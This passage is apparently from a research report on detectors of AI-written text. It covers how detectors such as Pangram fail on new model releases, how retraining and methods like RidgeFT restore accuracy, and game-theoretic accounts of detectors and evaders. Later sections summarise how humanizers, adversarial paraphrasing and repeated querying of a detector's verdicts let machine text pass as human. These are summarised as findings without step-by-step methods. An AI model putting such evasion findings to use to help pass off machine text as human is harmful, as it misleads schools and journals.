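Nakajima and Mizuno suspected that a detector transfers well between two models when the models use similar words. To measure similarity, they counted how often each word appears in all the rewrites by a version. This gives a frequency for each word, and together the frequencies add up to 1. They then compared the frequencies for each pair of versions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

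JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

Here P and Q are the word frequencies of the two versions, and M is their average. D(P‖M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P is from that average:

D(P‖M) = Σ P(w) × log₂[P(w) ÷ M(w)]

The sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary. The result is 0 if each word is equally frequent in both versions, and 1 if they share no words.

Suppose an old and a new model use only three words.

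| Word | Old model (P) | New model (Q) | Average (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| show | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| suggest | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| reveal | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

For the old model, "show" contributes 0.6 × log₂(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.351. "Suggest" contributes nothing, because both models use it equally often. "Reveal" contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.3) = −0.158. These add up to 0.192. For the new model, the contributions are −0.200, 0 and 0.368, which add up to 0.168. The divergence is the average of the two sums, which is 0.18.

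If the new model had changed less, using "show" half the time and "reveal" a fifth of the time, the divergence would be only about 0.016. A detector that associates "show" with machines would probably still work on this second model, but it could fail on the first.

For each of the 253 pairs among the 23 versions, Nakajima and Mizuno compared the divergence with the average detection rate of the two detectors, each tested on the other version's rewrites. The Spearman rank correlation was −0.85, where −1 would mean that every increase in divergence went with a lower detection rate. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions on which detection collapsed, were the two whose vocabulary differed most from their closest predecessor's.

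Newer models tend to differ more from old ones, so the correlation could reflect the passage of time. But when the researchers adjusted for the time between releases, the correlation weakened only to −0.79. It was −0.92 among versions from the same company and −0.74 among versions from different companies. Because the 253 pairs involve only 23 versions, they aren't independent, and an ordinary significance test would be misleading. The researchers instead shuffled the version labels 10,000 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation as strong as the real one.

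This doesn't prove that changes in vocabulary cause detectors to fail. When a company changes how it trains a model, the model's sentence structure, order of ideas and word choice may all change together. RoBERTa can use any of these to detect AI text, so its failures may come from one of the other changes.

The detector based on word frequencies uses only which words occur in each sentence, so only a change in vocabulary can defeat it. It failed at the same two releases as RoBERTa, and its correlation with the divergence was almost the same, at −0.83. RoBERTa may therefore rely heavily on vocabulary too. One way to test this directly would be to change the words in a set of rewrites, keep their structure, and check whether detection fell.

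Ren and colleagues found a similar relationship with a different measure. They represented each sentence's meaning and style as a list of numbers, then tested how often a simple classifier confused sentences from two models. Detectors transferred better between models that the classifier confused more often (correlation 0.755). The researchers call this only suggestive. GPT-5.5, for example, appeared close to Gemini 3 and Llama in a two-dimensional plot of the sentences, but detectors transferred poorly between it and other models.

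### Pangram's misses by model version

The detectors in the 23-version study were small and trained on a single journal. Pangram has trained on millions of texts of many kinds, so it might work better on text from new models. In September 2026, Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram 3.3.2 on each of the 23 versions' rewrites of the same 400 abstracts. They counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human-written, so "AI-assisted" counted as a detection.

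Pangram missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, with the other versions in between. Judging by the researchers' results for each discipline, it missed about 32% of all the rewrites. The miss rate ranged from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences.

Pangram released version 3.3.2 in May 2026 and Meta released Muse-Glimmer in August, so Pangram's developers can't have trained that version on Muse-Glimmer's text. They had already had nine months to train on text from GPT-5. This timing fits the idea that a detector fails on models missing from its training data.

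Another possible explanation is that rewrites preserving more of the human text are harder to detect, whether or not the model is new. By a measure of similarity in meaning, Muse-Glimmer's rewrites were on average among the closest to the human originals, and GPT-5's were the furthest. Muse-Glimmer also kept the largest share of the numbers in the originals. Even with Muse-Glimmer's rewrites in its training data, a RoBERTa detector caught 97.4% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, the lowest rate for any version included in training.

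Pangram's miss rate did not correlate significantly with release date across all 23 versions (Spearman correlation 0.25, p = 0.25). With so few versions, only a correlation of about 0.4 or more would be significant by the usual standard, so the test could have missed a modest trend. But even a real correlation of 0.25 would leave most of the variation in miss rate unexplained, and some recent versions were among the easiest to detect.

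### Pangram and GPT-5.4

The study of Pangram 3.3.2 tested one version of the detector on many models at a single point in time. For GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026, there are results from just after the release and from after Pangram's next major update. The 34% detection rate mentioned earlier comes from a test of Pangram 3.2 in which Ren and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and several older models rewrite the same 100 scientific abstracts from 2010. With so few texts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 44%.

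Pangram published a very different figure. The day after the release, Masrour (2026) reported in *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?* that the detector had flagged 1,135 of 1,141 GPT-5.4 texts (99.5%) as fully AI-generated, although the company had not yet trained it on that model. The texts covered a range of uses, including essays, emails and short stories.

Ren and colleagues suggest that the length of the texts or the way they prompted the model could explain the discrepancy. Pangram also made most of its errors on scientific writing in Epoch AI's imitation test. But these factors alone don't explain the discrepancy, because Pangram was nearly perfect on the older models' rewrites of the same abstracts. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.4 writes abstracts differently from earlier models but writes essays and stories in a similar style to theirs. Both figures could then be correct,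 but Pangram's would be a poor guide to how well the detector would work for a journal.

When it announced version 3.3 on 13 May, Pangram (2026) acknowledged that its detector had wrongly labelled some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. The company reported that detection had improved threefold for GPT-5.5 Pro and more than fourfold for Claude Opus 4.7, but did not give the underlying rates. Ren and colleagues retested GPT-5.4's abstracts after version 3.3.2 came out on 18 May, and Pangram flagged far more of them than before.

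The failure is surprising because, in the 23-version study, detectors trained on earlier OpenAI versions, including GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, caught at least 85% of GPT-5.4's rewrites. Pangram's stricter threshold may explain some of the difference, since those detectors flagged 1% of human abstracts and Pangram 3.3.2 flagged only one in 5,000. A strict threshold also explained many of an earlier Pangram model's misses on humanized text.

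Pangram may also have handled the change that defeated the smaller detectors well. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5, Emi (2025) reported in *Do AI Detectors Work Against GPT-5?* that Pangram could reliably detect the model's text without having trained on it. If this vendor test is representative, different detectors have trouble with different releases, and a detector that works on one new model may fail on the next.

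Pangram took about ten weeks to release a version that dealt with GPT-5.4's abstracts, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in the meantime. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI released a new version in its main series every nine weeks on average. A detector that needs ten weeks to adapt to each release could be out of date most of the time, although many releases require no update.

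### Evidence that detectors keep working

Some studies have found little loss of accuracy on newer models. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) describes an unusual detector that learns what machine text looks like and classifies anything outside that range as human. The paper reports that the detector, trained on RAID, a collection of text from older models, had a perfect AUROC on news text from GPT-4o. DeTeCtive, a rival detector, scored 0.75 on the same test.

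The result shows that a newer model isn't always harder to detect. But it covers one new model and one kind of text, and the test may have been easy for this detector. The detector's AUROC was only 0.93 on text from some of the models in RAID itself, including GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) tested detectors on essays from six OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and found that the detectors transferred well among several of the models. Student essays may have changed less between these models than scientific abstracts did. The study also measured performance by AUROC, which can stay high even when the detection rate at a strict threshold falls sharply.

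*EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests detectors on successive versions of language models. It contains text from 29 versions in seven model families. Some were updates that a company had released over time, and others were variants that someone had fine-tuned or pruned (made smaller by removing parts of the network). The researchers concluded that all 14 detection methods they tried struggled with changing models.

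A later study, *WAVEDETECT* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), used EvoBench to measure how much each detector's AUROC changed between versions of the same model. Its results look less alarming for some detectors. The table gives the largest change for each model.

| Detector | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.064 | 0.080 |
| RADAR | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.074 | 0.031 |
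| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.098 | 0.110 |
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 | 0.038 | 0.151 | 0.031 | 0.545 |

Binoculars and RADAR were fairly stable across model versions, while the old RoBERTa detector's results varied greatly on Gemini. But most of these versions are minor updates. The GPT-4o versions, for example, date from May, August and November 2024, and the 23-version study also found no collapse between them. The table therefore gives no reason to expect the same stability when a company releases a new generation. Binoculars was also far from accurate on the existing versions, with an average AUROC between 0.80 and 0.84.

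A third kind of evidence seems to show that detectors do better on newer models. *LLMTrace* (2025), which introduces a collection of human and machine text, compared two detectors' F1 scores with the release dates of the models that wrote the text. F1 rose by 0.109 per year for one detector and by 0.045 for the other, though the second increase wasn't statistically significant.

Detectors did better on the newer models in this test, probably because of what they had trained on. Newer commercial models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were well represented in the training data, whereas the oldest models were small open ones that rarely appeared in it. The researchers don't conclude that newer models are easier to detect in general. Isolating the effect of age would require comparing models of similar size and openness from different years, and this collection had too few of them.

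### Sudden drops and gradual decline

The best evidence suggests that detectors stay accurate for long periods, then suddenly lose accuracy when particular models are released. In the 23-version study, most releases did little harm to detectors trained on all the earlier versions, and then a single release defeated them. GPT-5 came out less than four months after GPT-4.1, while the detector trained on Qwen2.5 still worked well after almost two years. A developer therefore cannot rely on measuring a steady rate of decline and retraining on a fixed schedule.

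*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) also found that a detector's success on a new model depends on what the detector has learned, not only on the model's age. The study trained two classifiers on different collections of text and tested them on models released after both collections were complete. One classifier caught most text from DeepSeek and Gemini but failed on GPT-5.2. The other did well on GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek but missed much of Gemini's text.

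Sudden drops make sense if detectors mainly respond to the effects of instruction tuning, as Xu and colleagues argue. A company may reuse much of its instruction tuning for a minor update and change it substantially for a new generation. This would also explain why the new architectures of Qwen3 and Llama 4 did little harm to detectors, since architecture doesn't by itself determine which words a model tends to use. Companies publish too little about their training for anyone to confirm this.

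How often such drops occur is much less clear. Two of the 20 releases in the study caused a collapse. If the releases were independent, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. It could also differ for other kinds of text or for Claude models. There is even less evidence on commercial detectors, because nobody outside the companies has tested one on each new model as it came out.

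## What retraining restores and what it costs

Retraining a detector on text from a new model usually restores nearly all of the lost detection. But the retrained detector may miss text from some other model or flag more human writing. Developers can easily overlook these side effects if they test it only on the new model's text.

### One update, step by step

If a detector misses most of the text from a newly released model, its developers start by collecting samples. They can pay for access to a chatbot, but humanizer companies limit how much text each customer can process. Masrour and colleagues used one month's basic allowance on each humanizer website, and the resulting text made up only about 0.68% of their training data, so they oversampled it by a factor of 18.

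The developers then have the new model write mirrors of human texts. They can reuse the human texts from earlier rounds, so only the mirrors have to be new.

Next they mix the new mirrors with the old training data, because a detector trained only on the latest models can fail on earlier ones. They also keep human and machine texts in balance, because if the update contained only machine text, the network could reduce its training errors by labeling every text as machine-written.

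After retraining on this mixture, they can look for the network's worst mistakes and train again. In *Pangram at GenAI Detection Task 3*, Emi, Spero and Masrour (2025) searched a public collection for the machine texts their detector had misjudged most badly. They added these texts and their human counterparts to the training set and retrained. This resembles the hard negative mining described earlier, except that the search starts from machine texts the detector missed, not human texts it wrongly flagged.

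Retraining changes the detector's scores, so the developers have to set the threshold again, and a low target for false positives requires many human-written texts. With 5,000 texts, a 1% false positive rate leaves 50 above the threshold, which is enough to set it fairly accurately. A rate of 0.01% would leave half a text on average, so 5,000 texts are far too few.

Finally, they test the detector on several kinds of human writing and on text from the new model and every older model it is supposed to cover.

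### What retraining restores

In Nakajima and Mizuno's study of 23 model versions, training the detector on a version's own rewrites instead of its predecessors' raised the detection rate from 26.6% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 3.8% to 97.4% for Muse-Glimmer. With this training, the median detection rate across all 23 versions was 99.9%.

When the researchers also included the same company's earlier versions in the training data, the median was 99.3%. Keeping the old versions therefore worsened detection very little in most cases, even though each version supplied fewer texts to keep the total the same.

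These figures apply to abstracts that a model rewrote from key points. In the study's smaller experiments, detectors trained on the current version caught a median of 97.3% of such rewrites. When the models were asked only to improve the abstract's clarity and coherence, the median fell to 75.9%, and the rate for the hardest version was 36.6%. Retraining evidently restores less when the model is polishing a person's text, even if the detector was trained on other texts polished by that model.

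### Covering many models at once

A journal doesn't know which model an author used, so it has to screen for all of them. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated two ways to do this. In the first, the journal runs 23 detectors, each trained on rewrites from one version, and flags an abstract if any of them does. In the second, it uses a single pooled detector trained on rewrites from all 23 versions. The middle column of the table shows a variant of the first method with one threshold for the whole screen.

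| | Side by side, separate thresholds | Side by side, one threshold | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human abstracts flagged** | **11.9%** | **1.1%** | **0.8%** |
| Detection rate, median of 23 versions | 100% | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| Detection rate, GPT-4 | 100% | 99.9% | 94.4% |
| Detection rate, Qwen2.5 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 91.2% |
| Detection rate, Muse-Glimmer | 98.6% | 83.6% | 66.2% |

With separate thresholds, the side-by-side screen catches nearly all AI text but also flags about one in eight human abstracts. Each detector's threshold allows it to flag 1% of human abstracts, but the detectors flag partly different ones, so the share flagged by at least one is higher. That share is roughly midway between the 1% expected if all 23 detectors flagged the same abstracts and the 21% (1 − 0.99²³) expected if their errors were independent.

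When the researchers added the detectors in order of release date, the share of human abstracts flagged rose from 1.4% with one detector to 11.9% with all 23. The first 22 detectors together caught 82% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites without any training on that model. Part of that catch rate must come from the combined screen flagging text of any kind more often, though it still looks useful as a safeguard against new models.

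Recalibrating the screen as a whole removes most of the false flags. The recalibration converted each detector's score into a percentile, the share of human calibration abstracts that scored lower, and took the highest of the 23 percentiles as the screen's score. It then set one threshold that 1% of the calibration abstracts exceeded. An abstract that one detector places at the 99.2nd percentile would count as machine-written under the separate thresholds but would probably pass under the common one. Each detector has to be much stricter than before. If the detectors' errors were independent, each could flag only about 0.04% of human abstracts.

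The recalibrated screen still beat the pooled detector on nearly every version, at almost the same false positive rate. But it needs more computation, because every abstract goes through 23 networks instead of one. That is practical with small networks like those in the study, but less so for a commercial detector with billions of parameters. Each new model also takes a share of the 1% allowance, so the other detectors have to be a little stricter.

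The pooled detector is closer to how commercial products work, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even though it had trained on some of them. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer alone missed 2.6%. The gap may be because the pooled detector had too few examples to train on, with 3,164 rewrites in total, or about 138 from each version.

To check this, Nakajima and Mizuno trained pooled detectors on all the available rewrites, 23 times as many. These detectors missed an average of 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, slightly more than before, and the rate ranged from 10.7% to 74.7% across the ten random divisions of the papers. Some detectors trained this way on smaller pools did even worse. Of the 230 detectors in total, 22 caught less than half of the rewrites from a typical version in their own training data.

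A shortage of examples therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause. Better training settings might help, since the researchers kept the ones they had chosen for the smaller training sets. A larger network might help too. Their detectors had 125 million parameters, whereas the one Masrour and colleagues trained on humanized text had about 12 billion. But the experiment shows that developers can't assume a detector will recognise a model's text just because they included that model in the training data.

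### Retraining on humanized text

Detectors need the same kind of update for humanized text. Masrour and colleagues took web pages of high educational quality, had language models write counterparts to them, and ran both the human and the machine versions through the eight humanizers in their top tier. They cut the results into pieces of about 300 words and added them to the training data with their original labels. The table compares this detector with an otherwise similar one trained without humanized text, both tested on the same student essays.

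| | Without humanized training data | With humanized training data |
|---|---|---|
| Human essays flagged, default threshold | 0.27% | 3.40% |
| Machine text caught, default threshold | 100% | 100% |
| Humanized text caught, default threshold | 73.1% | 97.5% |
| Humanized text caught, 5% false positives | 95.7% | 98.3% |

At the default threshold, retraining seems to have solved most of the problem, but the retrained detector also flagged more than 12 times as many human essays as before.

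The last row gives a fairer comparison because both detectors have the same false positive rate. Retraining reduced the share of humanized text they missed from 4.3% to 1.7%, a much smaller gain than at the default threshold. Lowering the old detector's threshold could have produced most of that larger gain. Masrour and colleagues don't report how much humanized text the new detector would catch at the old false positive rate of 0.27%, the figure a school would most want to know.

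Another version of the training data included the output of all the tracked humanizers, not just the best ones. This raised detection at the default threshold to 98.9%, but the false positive rate rose to 6.0%. Typos and clumsy grammar usually indicate a human writer, but the worst humanizers also produce many of both, so a detector trained on their output can no longer use such errors as a reliable sign of human writing. This may explain the extra false positives, since school pupils and people learning English wrote many of the test essays.

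Leaving out the humanized human texts lowered detection to 95.6%, while the false positive rate barely changed. Labeling humanized human text as human therefore can't be the main reason the retrained detector flagged more human writing.

An update is worth more if it also helps against tools that were not in the training data. Masrour and colleagues tested this with two kinds of altered text from the public RAID collection. At a 5% false positive rate, retraining raised detection from 91.6% to 93.0% for paraphrased text and from 96.2% to 97.0% for text with substituted synonyms. These are small gains over a detector that was already good. The retrained detector's training data also included a small amount of RAID text, so the test was not entirely new to it.

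The humanizer that Masrour and colleagues trained to fool their own detector was a harder test. The retrained detector caught 93% of the humanizer's output at the default threshold and 100% at a threshold that allowed 5% false positives. But the researchers trained the humanizer only once, so the result doesn't show what would happen if someone kept improving it against the detector.

Adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered text much more for some detectors than for others. *MASH* (Gu, Li and Hu, 2026) trained detectors on text from its own evasion method. The share of such text that evaded detection fell from 92% to almost zero, but accuracy on unaltered text fell by 18.7% on average. By contrast, the code detector CodeGPTSensor+ lost almost no accuracy on unedited code after similar training.

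Retraining probably causes more false positives the more closely the altered text resembles human work. Renaming a few variables leaves most of a model's style in place, so a detector can learn to ignore the change. If a rewriting method has removed most of that style, a detector can catch the result only by moving its boundary closer to human writing, or so far that it flags some human writing as AI-generated.

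### Catastrophic forgetting

A full update requires developers to keep all their old training text and retrain on it each time. Sometimes they can't, because a data licence has expired or the computing cost is too high. A shortcut is to continue training the existing detector on the new text alone.

Retraining a detector on new text can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses much of what it learned earlier. The network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights. Training changes those weights to fit the new text, and nothing in ordinary training prevents the changes from making the network less accurate on old text.

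Most of the evidence on forgetting comes from a related task called attribution, which means naming the model that wrote a text. Attribution is harder than telling human from machine. In *On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a RoBERTa network trained on academic writing had an F1 of at least 0.98 when telling human text from any one model's text. When it had to choose among a human author and five models, its F1 was between 0.82 and 0.89, depending on the subject area. Zero-shot measures such as the Binoculars score did little better than guessing at this second task. They reduce a text to a single number, which makes it hard to separate six sources.

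Confusing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o-mini is an error in attribution but not in detection, so forgetting probably harms an ordinary detector less than attribution results suggest.

Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa to recognise a human author and four models, then tried several ways of updating it to recognise a fifth model. The table shows the average F1 over all six sources after each update.

| Update method | F1 over six sources |
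|---|---|
| Train on the new model's text | 0.599 |
| Also penalise changes in the network's earlier answers | 0.600 |
| Also replay a few stored old texts (a method called iCaRL) | 0.663 |
| Train on all old and new text together | 0.840 |

Replay is the most direct remedy for forgetting. The developers keep a small sample of old texts and mix it into each update, so if the network forgets an old source, it makes errors on those texts and learns from them. In this experiment, keeping fewer than 100 old texts recovered only about a quarter of the loss.

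Without using any old texts, the method in the second row penalises the network for answers that differ too much from those it gave before the update, but this hardly helped.

### Updates without the old texts

In *When New Generators Arrive*, Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) add new models to a detector without changing its network. Their method, RidgeFT, is a form of class-incremental learning, which means adding new categories to a classifier one after another. They train the network once on an initial set of sources and then freeze it. After that, the network only converts each text into a list of numbers, and a simple formula, updated whenever a model is added, uses those numbers to assign the text to a source.

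RidgeFT first reduces variation in the numbers that has more to do with topic or length than with the source, then expands each list to 4,096 numbers. For each source, it stores the sum of these lists and the sum of all the products between pairs of numbers in a list. The weights for all sources then come from one calculation, known as ridge regression:

W = (A + λI)⁻¹ B

Here A contains the sums of products over all sources, and each column of B contains the sum of one source's lists. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that keeps the weights from becoming too large. The formula uses only sums, so the developers can delete a source's texts once they have computed its sums.

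In a small example, each text is described by two numbers and each source has one text. Let a person's text be (1, 0) and an old model's be (0, 1), with λ = 1. Then A is the identity matrix, and the weights are (0.5, 0) for the person and (0, 0.5) for the old model. A text's score for a source is the sum of its numbers multiplied by that source's weights. If a new model produces the text (1, 1), that text scores 0.5 for both sources, so the classifier can't choose between them.

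To include the new model, the developers add its products to A and a third column to B. The rows of A become (2, 1) and (1, 2). The new weights are (0.375, −0.125) for the person, (−0.125, 0.375) for the old model and (0.25, 0.25) for the new one.

| Text | Score for the person | Score for the old model | Score for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), by the person | **0.375** | −0.125 | 0.25 |
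| (0, 1), by the old model | −0.125 | **0.375** | 0.25 |
| (1, 1), by the new model | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.5** |

Every text now scores highest for its true source, and the update did not require using the first two texts again. In practice, one source may have many more texts than another and would dominate the sums. RidgeFT therefore gives more weight to sources with fewer texts. In a test with only a fifth of the new model's data, this weighting raised the F1 for the new model from 0.760 to 0.878.

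Sun and colleagues tested RidgeFT on academic writing and social media posts, again with a human author, four known models and one new one. It averaged an F1 of 0.886 over all six sources, compared with 0.849 for the best competing method, which used replay. For the new model alone, RidgeFT scored 0.804, and no competitor exceeded about 0.70. Adding a model took a few seconds, while retraining a network on all 94,000 old and new texts took about 50 minutes. The stored sums and other data took up 782 MiB, or 46 MiB when compressed, with no loss of accuracy.

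The replay methods did much better in Sun and colleagues' test than in Liu and colleagues' earlier one. On the same collection of academic texts and with the same kind of network, iCaRL scored about 0.85 instead of 0.66. Sun and colleagues stored 100 texts for each old source and trained the network differently, so much of the forgetting in the earlier study may have come from its settings.

Freezing the network also limits how long this approach can keep working. If a future model differs from the old ones in ways the network never learned to represent, no formula can recover the difference from the network's output. Sun and colleagues trained a network on four sources and then added four models in order of release, from December 2023 to July 2024. The overall F1 fell steadily from 0.956 to 0.795. By the end, it was 0.888 for the original four sources and 0.702 for the last model added.

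In another test, F1 fell from 0.965 to 0.779 as the number of sources grew from 6 to 18. Some of this decline was unavoidable, because choosing among 18 sources is harder than among 6. But the F1 of a simpler method that used the same frozen network fell to 0.290, so the ridge calculation clearly helped. Sun and colleagues suggest many updates that take little compute, with an occasional full retraining of the network. None of the new models in the six-source tests was released after July 2024, so we don't know how well the method would work after a break like the one at GPT-5.

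RidgeFT recognised 95% to 98% of human texts, depending on the domain, and it mostly erred by confusing related models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. This is good for attribution, but as a detector it would wrongly flag 2% to 5% of human texts, which is too many for most schools. Developers would have to add a threshold that limits false positives, and Sun and colleagues don't report how much machine text the method would then catch.

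Paraphrasing also remains a problem for attribution, or identifying which model wrote a text. When Sun and colleagues ran machine-written texts through a paraphraser, RidgeFT's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 26.4%. Including paraphrased text in the network's initial training raised accuracy on paraphrased texts to 60.4%. These figures count any wrong answer as an error, so they don't show how many paraphrased texts passed as human.

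### Pangram's updates in 2026

Pangram's release history shows how often one vendor updates its detector. The descriptions and error rates that follow come from the company, except where an outside test is named.

Pangram released version 3.1 on 16 January 2026 (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 3.1*) and announced version 3.2 six weeks later (Thai, 2026, *Introducing Pangram 3.2*). The next major updates, versions 3.3 and 4, followed at intervals of about eleven weeks (Masrour and colleagues, version 3.3 model card; Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 4 Technical Report*).

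| Version | Date in 2026 | What the company said had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 27 February | Catches somewhat more machine text at the same false positive rate |
| 3.3 | 13 May | Catches more text from the latest models, more humanized text and more long machine texts; flags fewer non-native English writers |
| 3.3.1 | 15 May | Divides documents of over 450 words differently |
| 3.3.2 | 18 May | Fixes a bug, with changes to fewer than 3% of predictions |
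| 4 | 29 July (date of the report) | Works better on unfamiliar text, on text altered to evade detection and on documents that mix human and machine writing |

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 a week after version 3.2 of the detector, so that version was out of date for some kinds of text almost immediately. New models are only one reason to update. The detector's list of changes also includes improvements for humanizers, long documents and mixed authorship.

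Even a minor update can affect users. A change to just under 3% of predictions is large for a product whose claimed error rates are mostly well below 1%, although the model card doesn't show how many of those texts switched between "human" and "AI". In principle, an essay submitted on 14 May could have received a different verdict five days later.

The model card for version 3.3 reports a false positive rate of 0.01% on about 65,000 biomedical papers and a miss rate of 0.00% on about 48,000 machine-written academic texts. Nakajima and Mizuno's test of version 3.3.2 supports only the false positive rate, since the detector missed about a third of the machine rewrites. The company's miss rate was probably measured mostly on mirrors, which keep less of the human original than rewrites do.

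For version 4, Glickenhaus and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or one in about 24,000 texts, a miss rate of 0.34% and an AUROC of 0.9916. These figures can't all describe the same scores on the same texts, because a detector that catches 99.66% of machine text while flagging almost no human text must have an AUROC of at least 0.9966. The difference is small, but it suggests that the figures combine results from different tests or different kinds of output.

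Pangram also claims that version 4 catches 98.83% of text from 13 common humanizers, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. In an outside test, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that the detector caught 70.8% of the non-English machine text in a benchmark. That was about twice the share an openly available detector caught, but far below the rate Pangram reports for machine text overall.

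The Decoder reports that the new version also raised the price of automated access between twofold and tenfold, depending on the length of the document. Customers could keep using version 3 only until 30 September. Nakajima and Mizuno had tested version 3.3.2 earlier that month, so Pangram had already withdrawn it by the time their study appeared.

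## Detectors and evaders responding to each other

Pangram's major updates in 2026 came six to eleven weeks apart, but someone with access to the detector can check a text, change it and check it again within minutes, and repeat this until it passes. Retraining therefore helps only until evaders have had time to test the new version.

### The order of moves

Researchers study this kind of contest as strategic classification, in which one side publishes a rule for classifying people or their work and the other changes what it submits to get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that favours children from homes with many books, because the number of books predicts academic success. Parents who learn of the rule can buy an attic full of unread books, and the number of books then predicts success much less well.

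In their model, a player called Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives 1 to whatever it accepts and −1 to whatever it rejects. A player called Contestant starts with an input x and can replace it with another input y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant chooses the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

Contestant gains 2 from having an input accepted instead of rejected, so it changes a rejected input only if reaching an accepted one costs less than 2. With a detector, the input is a chatbot's text and the change is a rewrite, whose cost includes money, time and any loss of quality. If the cheapest rewrite that passes costs 1.5, rewriting is worthwhile. If an update to the detector raises that cost to 2.5, rewriting is no longer worthwhile, so a detector can be useful even when some rewrite would still pass.

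Game theorists call this kind of contest between detectors and evaders a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. When one side's gain is the other's loss, responding is never worse than committing, because the responder knows the other side's choice. Developers commit to a detector when they publish it, and it then has to catch every rewrite an evader might try, because the evader needs only one that passes as human.

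Developers can allow for some rewriting when they set the cut-off score. Suppose rewriting can lower a text's score by at most 0.3 before the loss of quality outweighs the benefit of passing. A machine text that scores 0.85 can then fall to 0.55, which passes if the cut-off is 0.6 but not if it is 0.5. For a broad class of cost functions, Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can learn a classifier almost as good as the best possible one when people respond to it this way. In their tests on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, this approach beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' cost function was only roughly right.

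The lower cut-off also flags people whose own writing scores between 0.5 and 0.6, who would have to change their prose to avoid a false accusation. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that making a classifier harder to game can widen the gap between the burdens it places on disadvantaged and advantaged groups. People writing in a second language could be the disadvantaged group, since some detectors already flag them more often.

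The order of moves can also change. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) show that it depends on how often each side updates, with the faster side in effect responding to the slower one. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers can fit their emails to it. But if its operators retrain it every few hours and the spammers adapt once a week, the spammers have to anticipate how the filter will change. The developers of AI-text detectors are currently the slower side.

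Responding to the other side isn't always an advantage. In one standard model that Zrnic and colleagues analyse, both sides do better if the people being classified commit first. This is possible only because the two sides' interests in the model aren't directly opposed, whereas they are opposed when someone tries to pass off machine text as human.

### Limits on evaders

This advantage is largest for an evader with unlimited time and free access to the detector's scores, but most evaders have neither.

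Rewriting usually makes a text worse, as the tests of humanizers showed, and someone has to check the result for altered facts. These drawbacks may matter less to a student who only needs a passing grade than to a company publishing under its own name.

Evaders also need feedback. In the earlier example, where each rewrite had a 20% chance of passing, the evader's chance of success falls from 89% with ten attempts to 36% with two. A vendor can limit the number of checks or charge more for them, and a school can use a detector that its students can't open. These restrictions slow evaders down but don't stop them. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust defence, because information about a classifier can leak and outsiders can often work out how it behaves from its verdicts. Vendors also have to give customers some access, and Ren and colleagues showed that an evader can defeat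 a detector by seeing only its verdicts.

*Adversarial Paraphrasing* found that text rewritten to evade one detector often evades others too, so a student may get past a school's detector without knowing which one it is. Because they don't know which detector they face, many people rely on a general-purpose humanizer. Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram against this kind of evasion, not against text adjusted to evade Pangram in particular.

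All these obstacles make evasion harder but do not remove the reason for it. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) makes this point about defences in scientific publishing, where authors and reviewers still benefit from using AI after a journal introduces a detector.

### Three rounds of evasion and retraining

*Performative Prediction* (2020) reports that institutions facing strategic behaviour commonly retrain their classifier on what people submit in response to the last version. Ren and colleagues simulated this cycle for AI-text detectors.

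The human texts were scientific abstracts from 2020, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote the machine versions. In each round, an evader with free access to the latest detector looked for a way to rewrite the machine text so that it would usually pass as human while keeping its substance. The researchers then trained a new detector on labelled examples of all the machine text from earlier rounds, and the evader attacked that one.

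The first round used text meant to evade Pangram. The researchers couldn't retrain Pangram, so they replaced it in the later rounds with small detectors of their own. These classified single sentences, while Pangram classified whole abstracts because it isn't meant for text as short as a sentence.

Pangram caught 96.0% of the ordinary machine abstracts but only 27.0% of those written to evade it. An "AI-assisted" verdict counted as half a detection. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of human and machine text it classified correctly, fell from 98% to 63.5%. These figures imply that Pangram flagged no human abstracts in either test, so the whole drop came from machine abstracts it missed.

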